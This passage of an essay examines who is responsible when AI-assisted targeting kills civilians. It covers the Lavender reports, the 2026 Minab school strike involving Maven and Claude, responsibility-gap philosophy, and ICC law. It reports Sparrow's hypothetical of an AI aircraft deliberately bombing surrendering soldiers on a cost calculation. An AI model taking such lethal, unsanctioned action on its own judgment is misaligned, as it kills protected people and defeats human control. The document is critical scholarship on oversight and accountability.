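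One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving him as a target, and felt that his approval was only a formality. He mainly checked that the person was a man, on the reasoning that the armed groups had no women fighters, so a woman's name or voice pointed to an error. This check would reveal that a militant's phone was now in his sister's hands, but it could not identify a male aid worker or police officer who had been flagged because his pattern of calls resembled a militant's.

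The officers also said that the army had authorised this use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been listed by mistake. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this figure does not show how many people it attacked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 would have taken one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

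The 20 seconds covered only approving a person as a target. According to the officers, separate software then alerted the army when the person entered his family home, and in the early weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. People set that limit, and many of the reported deaths would raise questions of proportionality even if Lavender had identified the militant correctly.

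The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own directives.

These accounts conflict on what the system did and on what people did with it. Six officers described a similar practice, which makes it more than a rumour, but they all spoke to the same journalist, and the *Guardian* published accounts it had received from him. The army's statement describes what analysts were required to do, which does not rule out that some took 20 seconds. Records of which files analysts opened before approving a name could resolve much of the conflict, but Israel has not published any.

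No official inquiry has published findings on Lavender, and nobody is publicly known to have been punished, or to have received compensation, for a strike attributed to it. A bereaved family in Gaza would have trouble starting a claim, because nothing at the strike site shows whether a relative's name came from Lavender, an informer or an intercepted call. If the officers are right, Lavender is the clearest example of nominal control on record. The evidence cannot establish how common the 20-second review was or how many people died because of a wrong rating.

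### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg reconstruction in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials have said at least 175 died. The missiles flew to coordinates that American officers had prepared.

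The US government has said little officially about the school strike and has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, the defence secretary said that a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, would investigate (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The journalist Zev Shalev writes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) that Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

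Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The elections have passed, but on 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by *The Atlantic*, still listed the cause of the strike as undisclosed. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would not begin while the investigation remained officially unfinished.

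#### What the UN investigators found

The only published findings by an official body come from the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran. On 17 September it announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found no sign of military use at the school. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which is more than negligence. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found the school, not the naval base next door, to be the intended point of impact.

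"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the findings are not legally binding. The State Department said it gave them no credibility. The mission named the state but did not identify which officer knew what.

#### What unnamed officials say went wrong

Journalists' sources broadly agree that the error came from American records, which still classified the school's site as military although it no longer belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. In March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *U.S. at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A wall had separated the school from the base for about a decade, and satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and walls in blue and pink.

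An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). But the analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, and nobody corrected the database entry, although others reviewed the building several more times. US doctrine allows but does not require a commander to order a further check of the intelligence behind a target, which would cover new imagery and disagreements about what a site is. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it is not publicly established whether this one was properly checked.

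The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed haste and staff cuts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hegseth had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the Minab site. It is uncertain whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

The UN mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, whereas the leaks describe an old classification that nobody corrected. Both could be true, but they would lead an investigator to different people.

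#### Whether AI had a role

American forces used AI in the campaign. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), Cooper said publicly that it helped staff process large amounts of information while humans kept the final decision. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside it and helped rank targets, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The scale is unclear. Military Times, relying on *The Washington Post*, mentions hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes about 1,000 suggestions to Claude.

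Accounts of AI's role in the school strike differ. In March, former military officials said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that the site would have come from a list people had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the changes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role in the strike unclear. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources inside the investigation described a larger role for AI. They said that staff had entered the site in Maven with the wrong classification, and that it had then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which the sources considered over-reliance on the software.

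Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Another unnamed source said that after the strike the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

These accounts are partly compatible. People could have created the wrong record and Maven could have passed it to staff who trusted the software to catch such errors, but no official finding confirms this. In November Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the armed services committee, was still asking for confirmation. *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, an article from the Iranian outlet ABNA24, quotes her as saying there was "no reason to believe" AI had been involved in targeting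 in the war. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's statement, and it shows how little even a senator on the relevant committee can establish.

Whether AI contributed to this attack is therefore unknown, as is how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, but this describes the whole process, not the review of one building. The strike doesn't support any lesson about AI, including Albergotti's suggestion that a machine would probably have avoided the mistake. No one is publicly known to have been punished or to have paid compensation, whereas the US military disciplined personnel within months of its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

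### Why the Kargu-2 report is not a fifth case

News stories have often named Libya as the place where an autonomous weapon first hunted people. The claim comes from a UN panel of experts, which reported in March 2021 on fighting near Tripoli the year before. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had pursued retreating soldiers. It added that the systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

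That sentence describes what the drone's programming allowed. The panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say that one had killed anybody. STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator has to select the target. Without a date, a victim or a record of the mode in use, nobody can determine who decided or who should have answered for it.

### The incidents compared

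| Incident | Human role | Stated cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain ordered the shot after about 3 minutes 40 seconds | Official inquiry: crew error under stress; Aegis worked as designed | No punishment; US paid $61.8 million to Iranian families without admitting liability |
| Patriot, 2003 | Tornado: crew fired after about a minute. F/A-18: by Scharre's account, an automatic launch under supervision | Official inquiries: misclassification, poor identification and communications, training to trust the software | Recommendations for more operator control; no court martial or manufacturer's payment publicly known |
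| Lavender, from 2023 | Unnamed officers: about 20 seconds to approve a person. Army: independent examination by analysts | No published official finding | No punishment or payment publicly known |
| Minab, 2026 | Officers prepared the coordinates; time spent on the school unknown | UN mission: reckless failure to verify. Unnamed US officials: old data, haste, staff cuts, over-reliance on Maven | Pentagon report unpublished; no punishment or payment publicly known |

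## Do autonomous weapons leave no one responsible?

As far as the public knows, no one has stood trial over the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns, Lavender or Minab. Secrecy, politics and missing records may explain that. Some philosophers have suggested a deeper reason: if a machine made the decisive choice, there may be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible, even after an honest investigation with perfect records. They call this a responsibility gap. If it exists, the operator, the programmer and the manufacturer of the van system could each be right to deny responsibility.

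### Matthias on machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is solely responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. In Matthias's view, an operating manual, written or unwritten, passes control to users by describing how the product will behave.

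No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the flow of passengers. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The lifts have changed their own settings since installation, so the manufacturer did not write the rule that caused the delay.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

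1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having real alternatives.
2. Nobody can predict or control everything that a machine will do if it learns during use.
3. For some of its behaviour, therefore, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
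5. Society therefore faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

One objection to the second premise is that a machine can be unpredictable in a single case but predictable over thousands. Matthias replies that statistics on how well most lifts perform don't rule out errors, so they don't determine who is responsible for a particular one. He is right about the particular error, but whoever installs the lifts knows that some passengers will wait too long and can decide whether to accept that.

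The fourth premise is much weaker for weapons than for lifts. An army can freeze the software before fielding a weapon and test the frozen version. The van case doesn't require the system to learn during use. The software may still be too complex for anyone to explain its outputs, but testers can measure how often it is wrong.

Matthias also explains why adding a human checker may not help. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis, but if an expert were available for every machine, the machines would be unnecessary. Similarly, an army that buys targeting software because it has too few analysts can put a person at the screen, but it cannot easily supply the hours of analysis that the software replaced.

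### Sparrow on weapons that choose

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. There was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked whom to charge instead, and argued:

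1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers cannot, because they neither control nor predict the choices of a weapon that learns.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence such a weapon but do not determine what it attacks.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
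6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

The fifth step is implicit. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and had to find new rules for them, whereas Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow was writing about future weapons. He compared existing ones to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He thought that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, until combat became too fast for people to be involved. Even then, he saw a version of the problem in fighter cockpits where software turns radar data into icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot who trusted it is responsible. The van operator is in much the same position. Sparrow (2016) later accepted in *Robots and respect*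 that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had allowed.

### Whether someone must answer for every death

Sparrow's first premise rests on respect for the dead. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person.

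Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that the important question is how a weapon distributes risk. They compare weapons with bridges. The driver is responsible if a bridge collapses because he drove a seven-tonne lorry over it despite a five-tonne limit, and the builder is responsible if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the "tolerance level", and some harm that is nobody's fault can remain even after everyone has met it.

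Simpson and Müller address the objection that people who use a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians in an enemy country did not ask for the weapon. They compare ways of reducing a danger that threatens 20 million people, and take two of these ways from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
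| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Reduction for most, increase for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction for all | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Fewer people die under the third policy than under the second, but it puts a minority in greater danger for the sake of the rest, which seems wrong. The last policy is unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can be like the last policy. The soldiers they replace face no risk, and enemy civilians face less than they would from a human army. Simpson and Müller require that the risk to civilians be lower than with an all-human force and as low as the technology allows.

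A defender of Sparrow can answer that even if the risk is lower, a bereaved family still does not know who decided to accept it. Simpson and Müller partly allow for this. They say that a company that sells a malaria drug with rare side effects may owe compensation even if it did nothing blameworthy. So their argument removes blame in some cases, but not all responsibility. The first premise remains plausible if it means that someone must be able to explain a death, but is less plausible if it means that someone must deserve punishment for it.

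The van system might well fail their first condition. Suppose human analysts used to recommend 20 vehicles per shift and were wrong about 10 per cent of them, while the software recommends 120 and is wrong about 5 per cent. An operator who approves every recommendation would attack six wrong vehicles per shift with the software, compared with two with the analysts, so the danger to civilians would triple even though the error rate had halved.

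Simpson and Müller also suggest that an engineer who meets the legal standard may escape blame if they could not reasonably have known that the standard was too lax. Official approval would then shift responsibility from the engineer to the public authorities that set the standard.

### Programmers

One of Sparrow's two reasons for excusing programmers is that the manufacturer may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepts that risk. But such a warning transfers responsibility to the buyer, so someone is still responsible. The buyer also accepts only the risks that the manufacturer disclosed. If the manual gave the van system's overall error rate as 5 per cent but left out a test in which 30 per cent of the recommended vans were civilian, the army did not knowingly accept the higher error rate.

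His other reason is that a truly autonomous weapon makes its own choices, so blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks this argument is confused about what the weapon is. If the weapon is not a moral agent, the people behind it are responsible, depending on what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible itself, and people must also ask whether they may send it to war or switch it off.

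Sparrow's paper answers that there is a middle case, and gives child soldiers as an example. They make decisions that their commanders do not fully control, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position. Simpson and Müller use the same example against him. They point out that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out, because he gave weapons to people who were not competent to use them.

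This seems right, and it weakens Sparrow's argument considerably. A weapon's independence does not excuse the people who released it if they had reason to doubt its decisions. But the child soldier example applies more directly to commanders than to programmers, because someone who wrote a small part of the software years earlier, for a different purpose, has not armed anyone.

### Commanders

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and defines control strictly. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in any of them without that order.

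Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The commander did not control that outcome, because in a slightly different situation the same order might have led the weapon to bomb something else or nothing. But the commander did control whether the weapon was there, and so whether anyone faced the risk. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but that doesn't excuse the killer.

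Most commanders have better intentions than the killer, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue case. The person in charge orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The order may have been reasonable and the person who gave it may not be to blame, but it is still fair to ask that person for an explanation.

Himmelreich's argument shows only that the commander is responsible for taking a risk, not for these particular deaths. Once the weapon is on patrol, it is certain to attack either some target or none, so control over that "outcome" is just control over the decision to send it. His conclusion is also limited to commanders who had a real choice about deployment, and he leaves open when they deserve blame. If headquarters had ordered every unit to use the van system, the local commander would be responsible for less and headquarters for more.

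For weapons with a known error rate, Himmelreich's argument is stronger than Matthias's. Where the rate is unknown, Himmelreich argues that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes mistake its target. That is enough to require a commander to explain the decision, but it is weak support for serious blame, particularly if competent testers had reported that errors were very rare.

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for a weapon's actions. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like signing a blank cheque. A volunteer has less cause to complain of unfair treatment, which answers part of Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for things they did not control.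 But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, just as a man who offers to go to prison for his brother's theft does not become the thief. The proposal works better for settling who must explain a strike or resign over it.

### The machine itself

Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that people took seriously. He argues that such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to die would be as troubling as sending a human soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this problem with punishing robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

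Engineers can prevent further crimes by retraining the software, which is one aim of punishment, but this repairs the machine rather than punishing it. Even if the next version recognised vans better, a family whose relatives died in the van would not think that anyone had answered for the deaths. Sparrow's premise that a machine cannot be punished is his most secure, at least for present machines, but it also matters least, because nobody needs to punish the machine if a person is responsible.

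### Groups

Sparrow looked for an individual to hold responsible. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, agreed that there would not always be one, but argued that military and arms-industry organisations, or even the military-industrial complex as a whole, might be responsible instead. By 2024 Taylor was more doubtful, finding that models of collective responsibility either did not fit such cases or failed to remove the drawbacks of having no responsible individual. Wood (2024), who defends off-the-loop weapons, replied that in almost all cases one or more people will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon.

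*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes how a group can reach a decision that each member can disown. This could happen in weapons approval. Three imaginary officials review the van system, which must meet three conditions, and decide by majority vote whether it meets each one.

| Official | Accurate enough? | Lawful targets? | Enough time for operators? | Official's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
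| A | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |

The system passes although all three officials think it should fail, and after the strike each can point to a vote against it. That excuse is weak, because each official could see the result and object, and someone chose the voting procedure. But a victim's family could spend years establishing this. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues more generally that the responsibility gap supposedly created by AI comes down to familiar problems about shared work and collective agents.

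### Blame, legal liability and the duty to explain

In much of this dispute, people use "responsibility" to mean different things. One is blame, a judgment that a person acted badly. Another is legal liability, which depends on rules that can require a blameless person to pay or spare someone who deserves blame. A third is the duty to explain, which applies to people who risked others' lives, even if they had good reasons.

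| Writer | Blame | Legal liability | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Unfair without control | Generally treats it together with moral responsibility | Recognises it as one meaning of responsibility |
| Sparrow | Unfair to programmers and commanders | Punishing the commander risks injustice | Relatives are entitled to an answer |
| Simpson and Müller | May fall on no one if all met the standard | A maker may still owe compensation | Not their main subject |
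| Robillard | Depends on what people should have known and could have done | Not his subject | Every harm calls for a search for its causes |
| Himmelreich | Depends on the care taken | Not his subject | The commander must justify the risk |

Sparrow and Himmelreich could therefore both be right about the same strike, because it might be unjust to imprison the commander but fair to make them explain the order to the families.

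The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous machines can create responsibility gaps but denies that these gaps must be a problem. His view is plausible if the gap concerns only blame. Most people would rather face a weapon that killed fewer civilians, even if nobody deserved punishment for the remaining deaths. His view is much less plausible if no one has to explain the deaths or compensate the families, who would then bear all the harm from a risk that others took. This already happens under the law. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product but that a wrongly targeted victim has "no real legal recourse".

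### Four situations that people call a gap

The van strike could leave the family without anyone to hold responsible for four quite different reasons.

- **No one is at fault.** The army tested the system well, the operator had ten minutes and live video, and the van still looked military because its driver had bought an old army vehicle and parked it beside a rocket launcher. Everyone took proper care. This is the only true gap in blame.
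- **Many people each did a little.** An engineer made the software slightly more sensitive, a manager shortened the training by a day and an officer removed one operator from the shift. No single change would have killed the family, but together they did.
- **Someone is at fault, but nobody can prove it.** An officer knew that operators were approving vans without looking and kept quiet. The log shows only the approvals.
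- **The law protects the person at fault.** Investigators can prove that a company hid a defect, but an immunity or a defence stops the family's claim.

Only the first situation directly supports Sparrow's argument. In the others, responsible people exist, but shared work, missing evidence or a legal rule is an obstacle to holding them accountable. Confusing these situations leads to the wrong remedy. For example, a new criminal offence would not restore a deleted recording, and better logs would not remove a company's immunity. The dismissal of the lawsuit that the victims' families brought over the Vincennes also does not prove that nobody was at fault.

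### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

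The van operator is easy to blame because the log contains the operator's name, the time and the word "approved". But the decisions that left the operator 20 seconds for each target are recorded in staffing plans, contracts and minutes, many of which are probably secret.

The historical incidents only partly support Elish. The American inquiry into the Vincennes attributed the disaster to the crew, not to Aegis, but nobody on the ship faced punishment. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown attributed it to a much wider range of causes. These cases suggest that an official account may blame the nearest human without that person suffering any legal consequence.

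Elish's idea does not clear every operator either. An operator who did not open a better picture that was available, or who joked with colleagues while approving strikes, would share the fault. The danger is that an investigation stops at the operator.

### Who is responsible for the van

Responsibility for a harm depends largely on what each person contributed to it, what they could foresee and control, what their role required, and what the evidence can prove. Each of these is harder to establish when human control is only nominal.

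| Fact | How nominal control obscures it in the van case |
|---|---|
| Causal contribution | The operator's approval released the weapon, but almost anyone in that seat would probably have approved |
| Foreseeability | Several people could foresee wrong strikes, but no one foresaw this one |
| Control | The operator could refuse but could not judge; the commander could slow the work down but never saw the van |
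| Role | The certificate makes the operator the safeguard, while the workload prevents the operator from doing that job |
| Evidence | The log records who approved, but not what the operator could see or who knew about the pace |

If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 120 recommendations in a shift are correct is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 1 in 470. Anyone who knew the error rate and the workload could therefore be almost certain that the system would recommend at least one wrong target during the shift. They could also foresee that an operator with 20 seconds and one image might miss the error. The commander and the officials who issued the certificate were in a position to know both the error rate and the workload.

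On these facts, the people who could have reduced the number of recommendations, added operators or excluded vans are responsible in the van case, so there is no true responsibility gap. The approval button makes their responsibility harder to see. Himmelreich's argument applies to them more strongly than to the commander in his own example, because they knew how large the risk was. How much blame each deserves depends on what they knew and what pressures they faced, and it may be too little for a criminal conviction.

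They might say that they honestly believed the operator was checking each target. That would excuse them only if they had taken reasonable steps to find out. They could have done so with a test that included planted errors and lasted less than ten hours. The case would be much closer to a genuine accident if the army had run such a test under realistic conditions, the operators had done well, and the software had then failed in a way nobody could have anticipated.

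## The liability of operators and commanders

Several people could foresee that the van system would lead to wrongful strikes, but a criminal court needs proof of what a particular defendant intended, knew or risked. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. With no direct precedent, judges would have to apply rules that earlier courts developed in cases about snipers, shelling and militia attacks.

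### What the prosecution must prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a treaty of 1998. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined, though the court can still try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory. Under the statute, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, a document that helps judges interpret the statute, sets out three main elements:

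- The perpetrator directed an attack.
- The object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting.
- The perpetrator intended those civilians to be the object of the attack.

Nobody would dispute the second element in the van case. On the first, Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023) assumes for the sake of argument that an operator who validates a machine's choice of target directs the attack. The lawyer Paola Gaeta, whom Bo cites, thinks it unclear whether an attack that results from a system's failure is the user's act. The van operator's approval released the weapon, so a court would probably accept that the operator directed the attack.

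This is harder to say of a supervisor on the loop. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical weapon that is set to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to suspend the attack. The post asks whether it matters if the operator missed the danger or saw it and let the attack continue. It matters a great deal for the third element, because only an operator who saw the danger knew that civilians might die. But even then the prosecution would have to persuade the court that doing nothing can amount to directing an attack.

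Most prosecutions of operators would probably fail on the third element. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. The van operator meant to approve the strike and destroy the van, but did not know that the people inside were civilians.

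The ICC's 2014 judgment on Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, narrows the crime further. According to extracts published by the Case Matrix Network, the judges held that civilians must be the primary object of the attack. If soldiers attack a military target and civilians die incidentally, the soldiers may instead have committed the crime of launching an attack that they know will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Coco explains that this crime requires the defendant to have personally judged the harm excessive. An operator who does not know that a family is in the van has not made that judgment.

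### Whether accepting a risk is enough

Many operators will not want to kill civilians but will suspect that the target might be civilian and fire anyway. Lawyers in the English-speaking tradition call this recklessness, and many continental lawyers use the similar term *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a harm and accepting that it may happen.

The ICC does not generally base liability on foreseeing and accepting a risk. A 2009 decision in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba required awareness close to certainty, and in 2014 the appeal judges in the case of another Congolese defendant, Lubanga, spoke of virtual certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that the Katanga judges also rejected the lower standard. The court can treat an indiscriminate attack as evidence of intent, but the defendant must at least have known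 that civilians were there.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view. It convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo, for a campaign of sniping and shelling. The judges applied Additional Protocol I, which makes it a crime to "wilfully" attack civilians, and interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol also includes recklessness, but excludes ordinary negligence. The Galić trial judges also held that if a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

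The tribunal's decisions do not bind the ICC, whose statute is worded differently. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo argues that allowing recklessness or *dolus eventualis* would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack. However, she concludes that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because working with the machine changes what the person perceives and understands.

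An operator may have read in the manual that one recommendation in 20 is wrong, yet not have that risk in mind when approving the ninety-seventh target of a shift. Automation bias can therefore remove the awareness of risk that recklessness requires, which limits what a lower standard of fault could achieve against operators. Such a standard would do more against commanders and planners, who have time to read error reports and who decide how much risk to accept.

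### Honest mistakes

Article 32 of the International Criminal Court's statute allows a mistake of fact as a defence only if the mistake negates the mental element of the crime. Coco discusses a case very similar to that of the van, in which a drone identifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and requests permission to fire, and its operator agrees. Coco argues that the operator's mistake would usually negate the intent and knowledge that the court requires.

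The mistake has to be honest, but it does not have to be reasonable. Judges can still use an unreasonable belief as evidence of dishonesty. If an operator approved a strike on a van with children visibly climbing into it, the claim to have seen a military vehicle would be hard to believe. The mistake must also change the legal nature of the act. An operator who wanted to kill one civilian and hit another by mistake would have no defence, because both were civilians. An operator who noticed the machine's error but took advantage of it would also have no defence, because the operator was not mistaken.

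Suppose the van operator suspected that a second camera would show a family and deliberately did not check it. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that courts treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. No ICC decision had adopted this proposal when Coco wrote in 2023. Coco doubts that it would be enough, since an operator who avoided the facts might still not have intended to attack civilians.

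### When commanders answer for their subordinates

Commanders can commit a war crime directly, for example by ordering an attack on civilians. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, they can also be liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. The prosecution must show that:

- the commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime;
- the commander knew of the crime, or should have known, in the circumstances at the time, that subordinates were committing it or about to do so; and
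- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.

The ICC also requires the crime to have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, so rank alone does not establish it. Judges consider whether the commander could issue orders, ensure that troops obeyed them, discipline subordinates and withdraw forces.

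#### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon can count as a subordinate for this purpose because a commander can direct it, restrict it to an area, replace it or withdraw it from battle, much as with a soldier. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon. An officer can move a howitzer, but that does not make it a subordinate. A commander also cannot discipline a machine or refer it to a prosecutor, so two of the three duties under Article 28 would make no sense.

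Spadaro's view is more persuasive. On the machine's lack of intent, Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a commander can be liable even if a subordinate has an excuse, such as mental incapacity, and infer that a subordinate's wrongful act is enough without a guilty mind. But an excuse is an exception for particular people, whereas no machine can have a guilty mind. Their approach would also hold a commander liable for an unlawful attack that no human being had intended.

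#### Whether a person must have committed a crime

The operator is a subordinate even if the machine is not. Spadaro argues that the commander is liable under Article 28 only if the operator, or another human subordinate, committed a crime with all its elements, including the required state of mind. An operator who made an honest mistake committed no such crime, so the commander is not liable under this doctrine.

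This gives nominal control a perverse legal effect. The less chance operators have to notice that a target is civilian, the stronger their defence of mistake becomes. That defence also protects the commander, even if the commander is why they had so little chance. The rule assumes that a superior's main failing is to let guilty subordinates act, so it does not fit a superior who puts innocent subordinates in a position where they are bound to make mistakes.

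#### When error reports give notice

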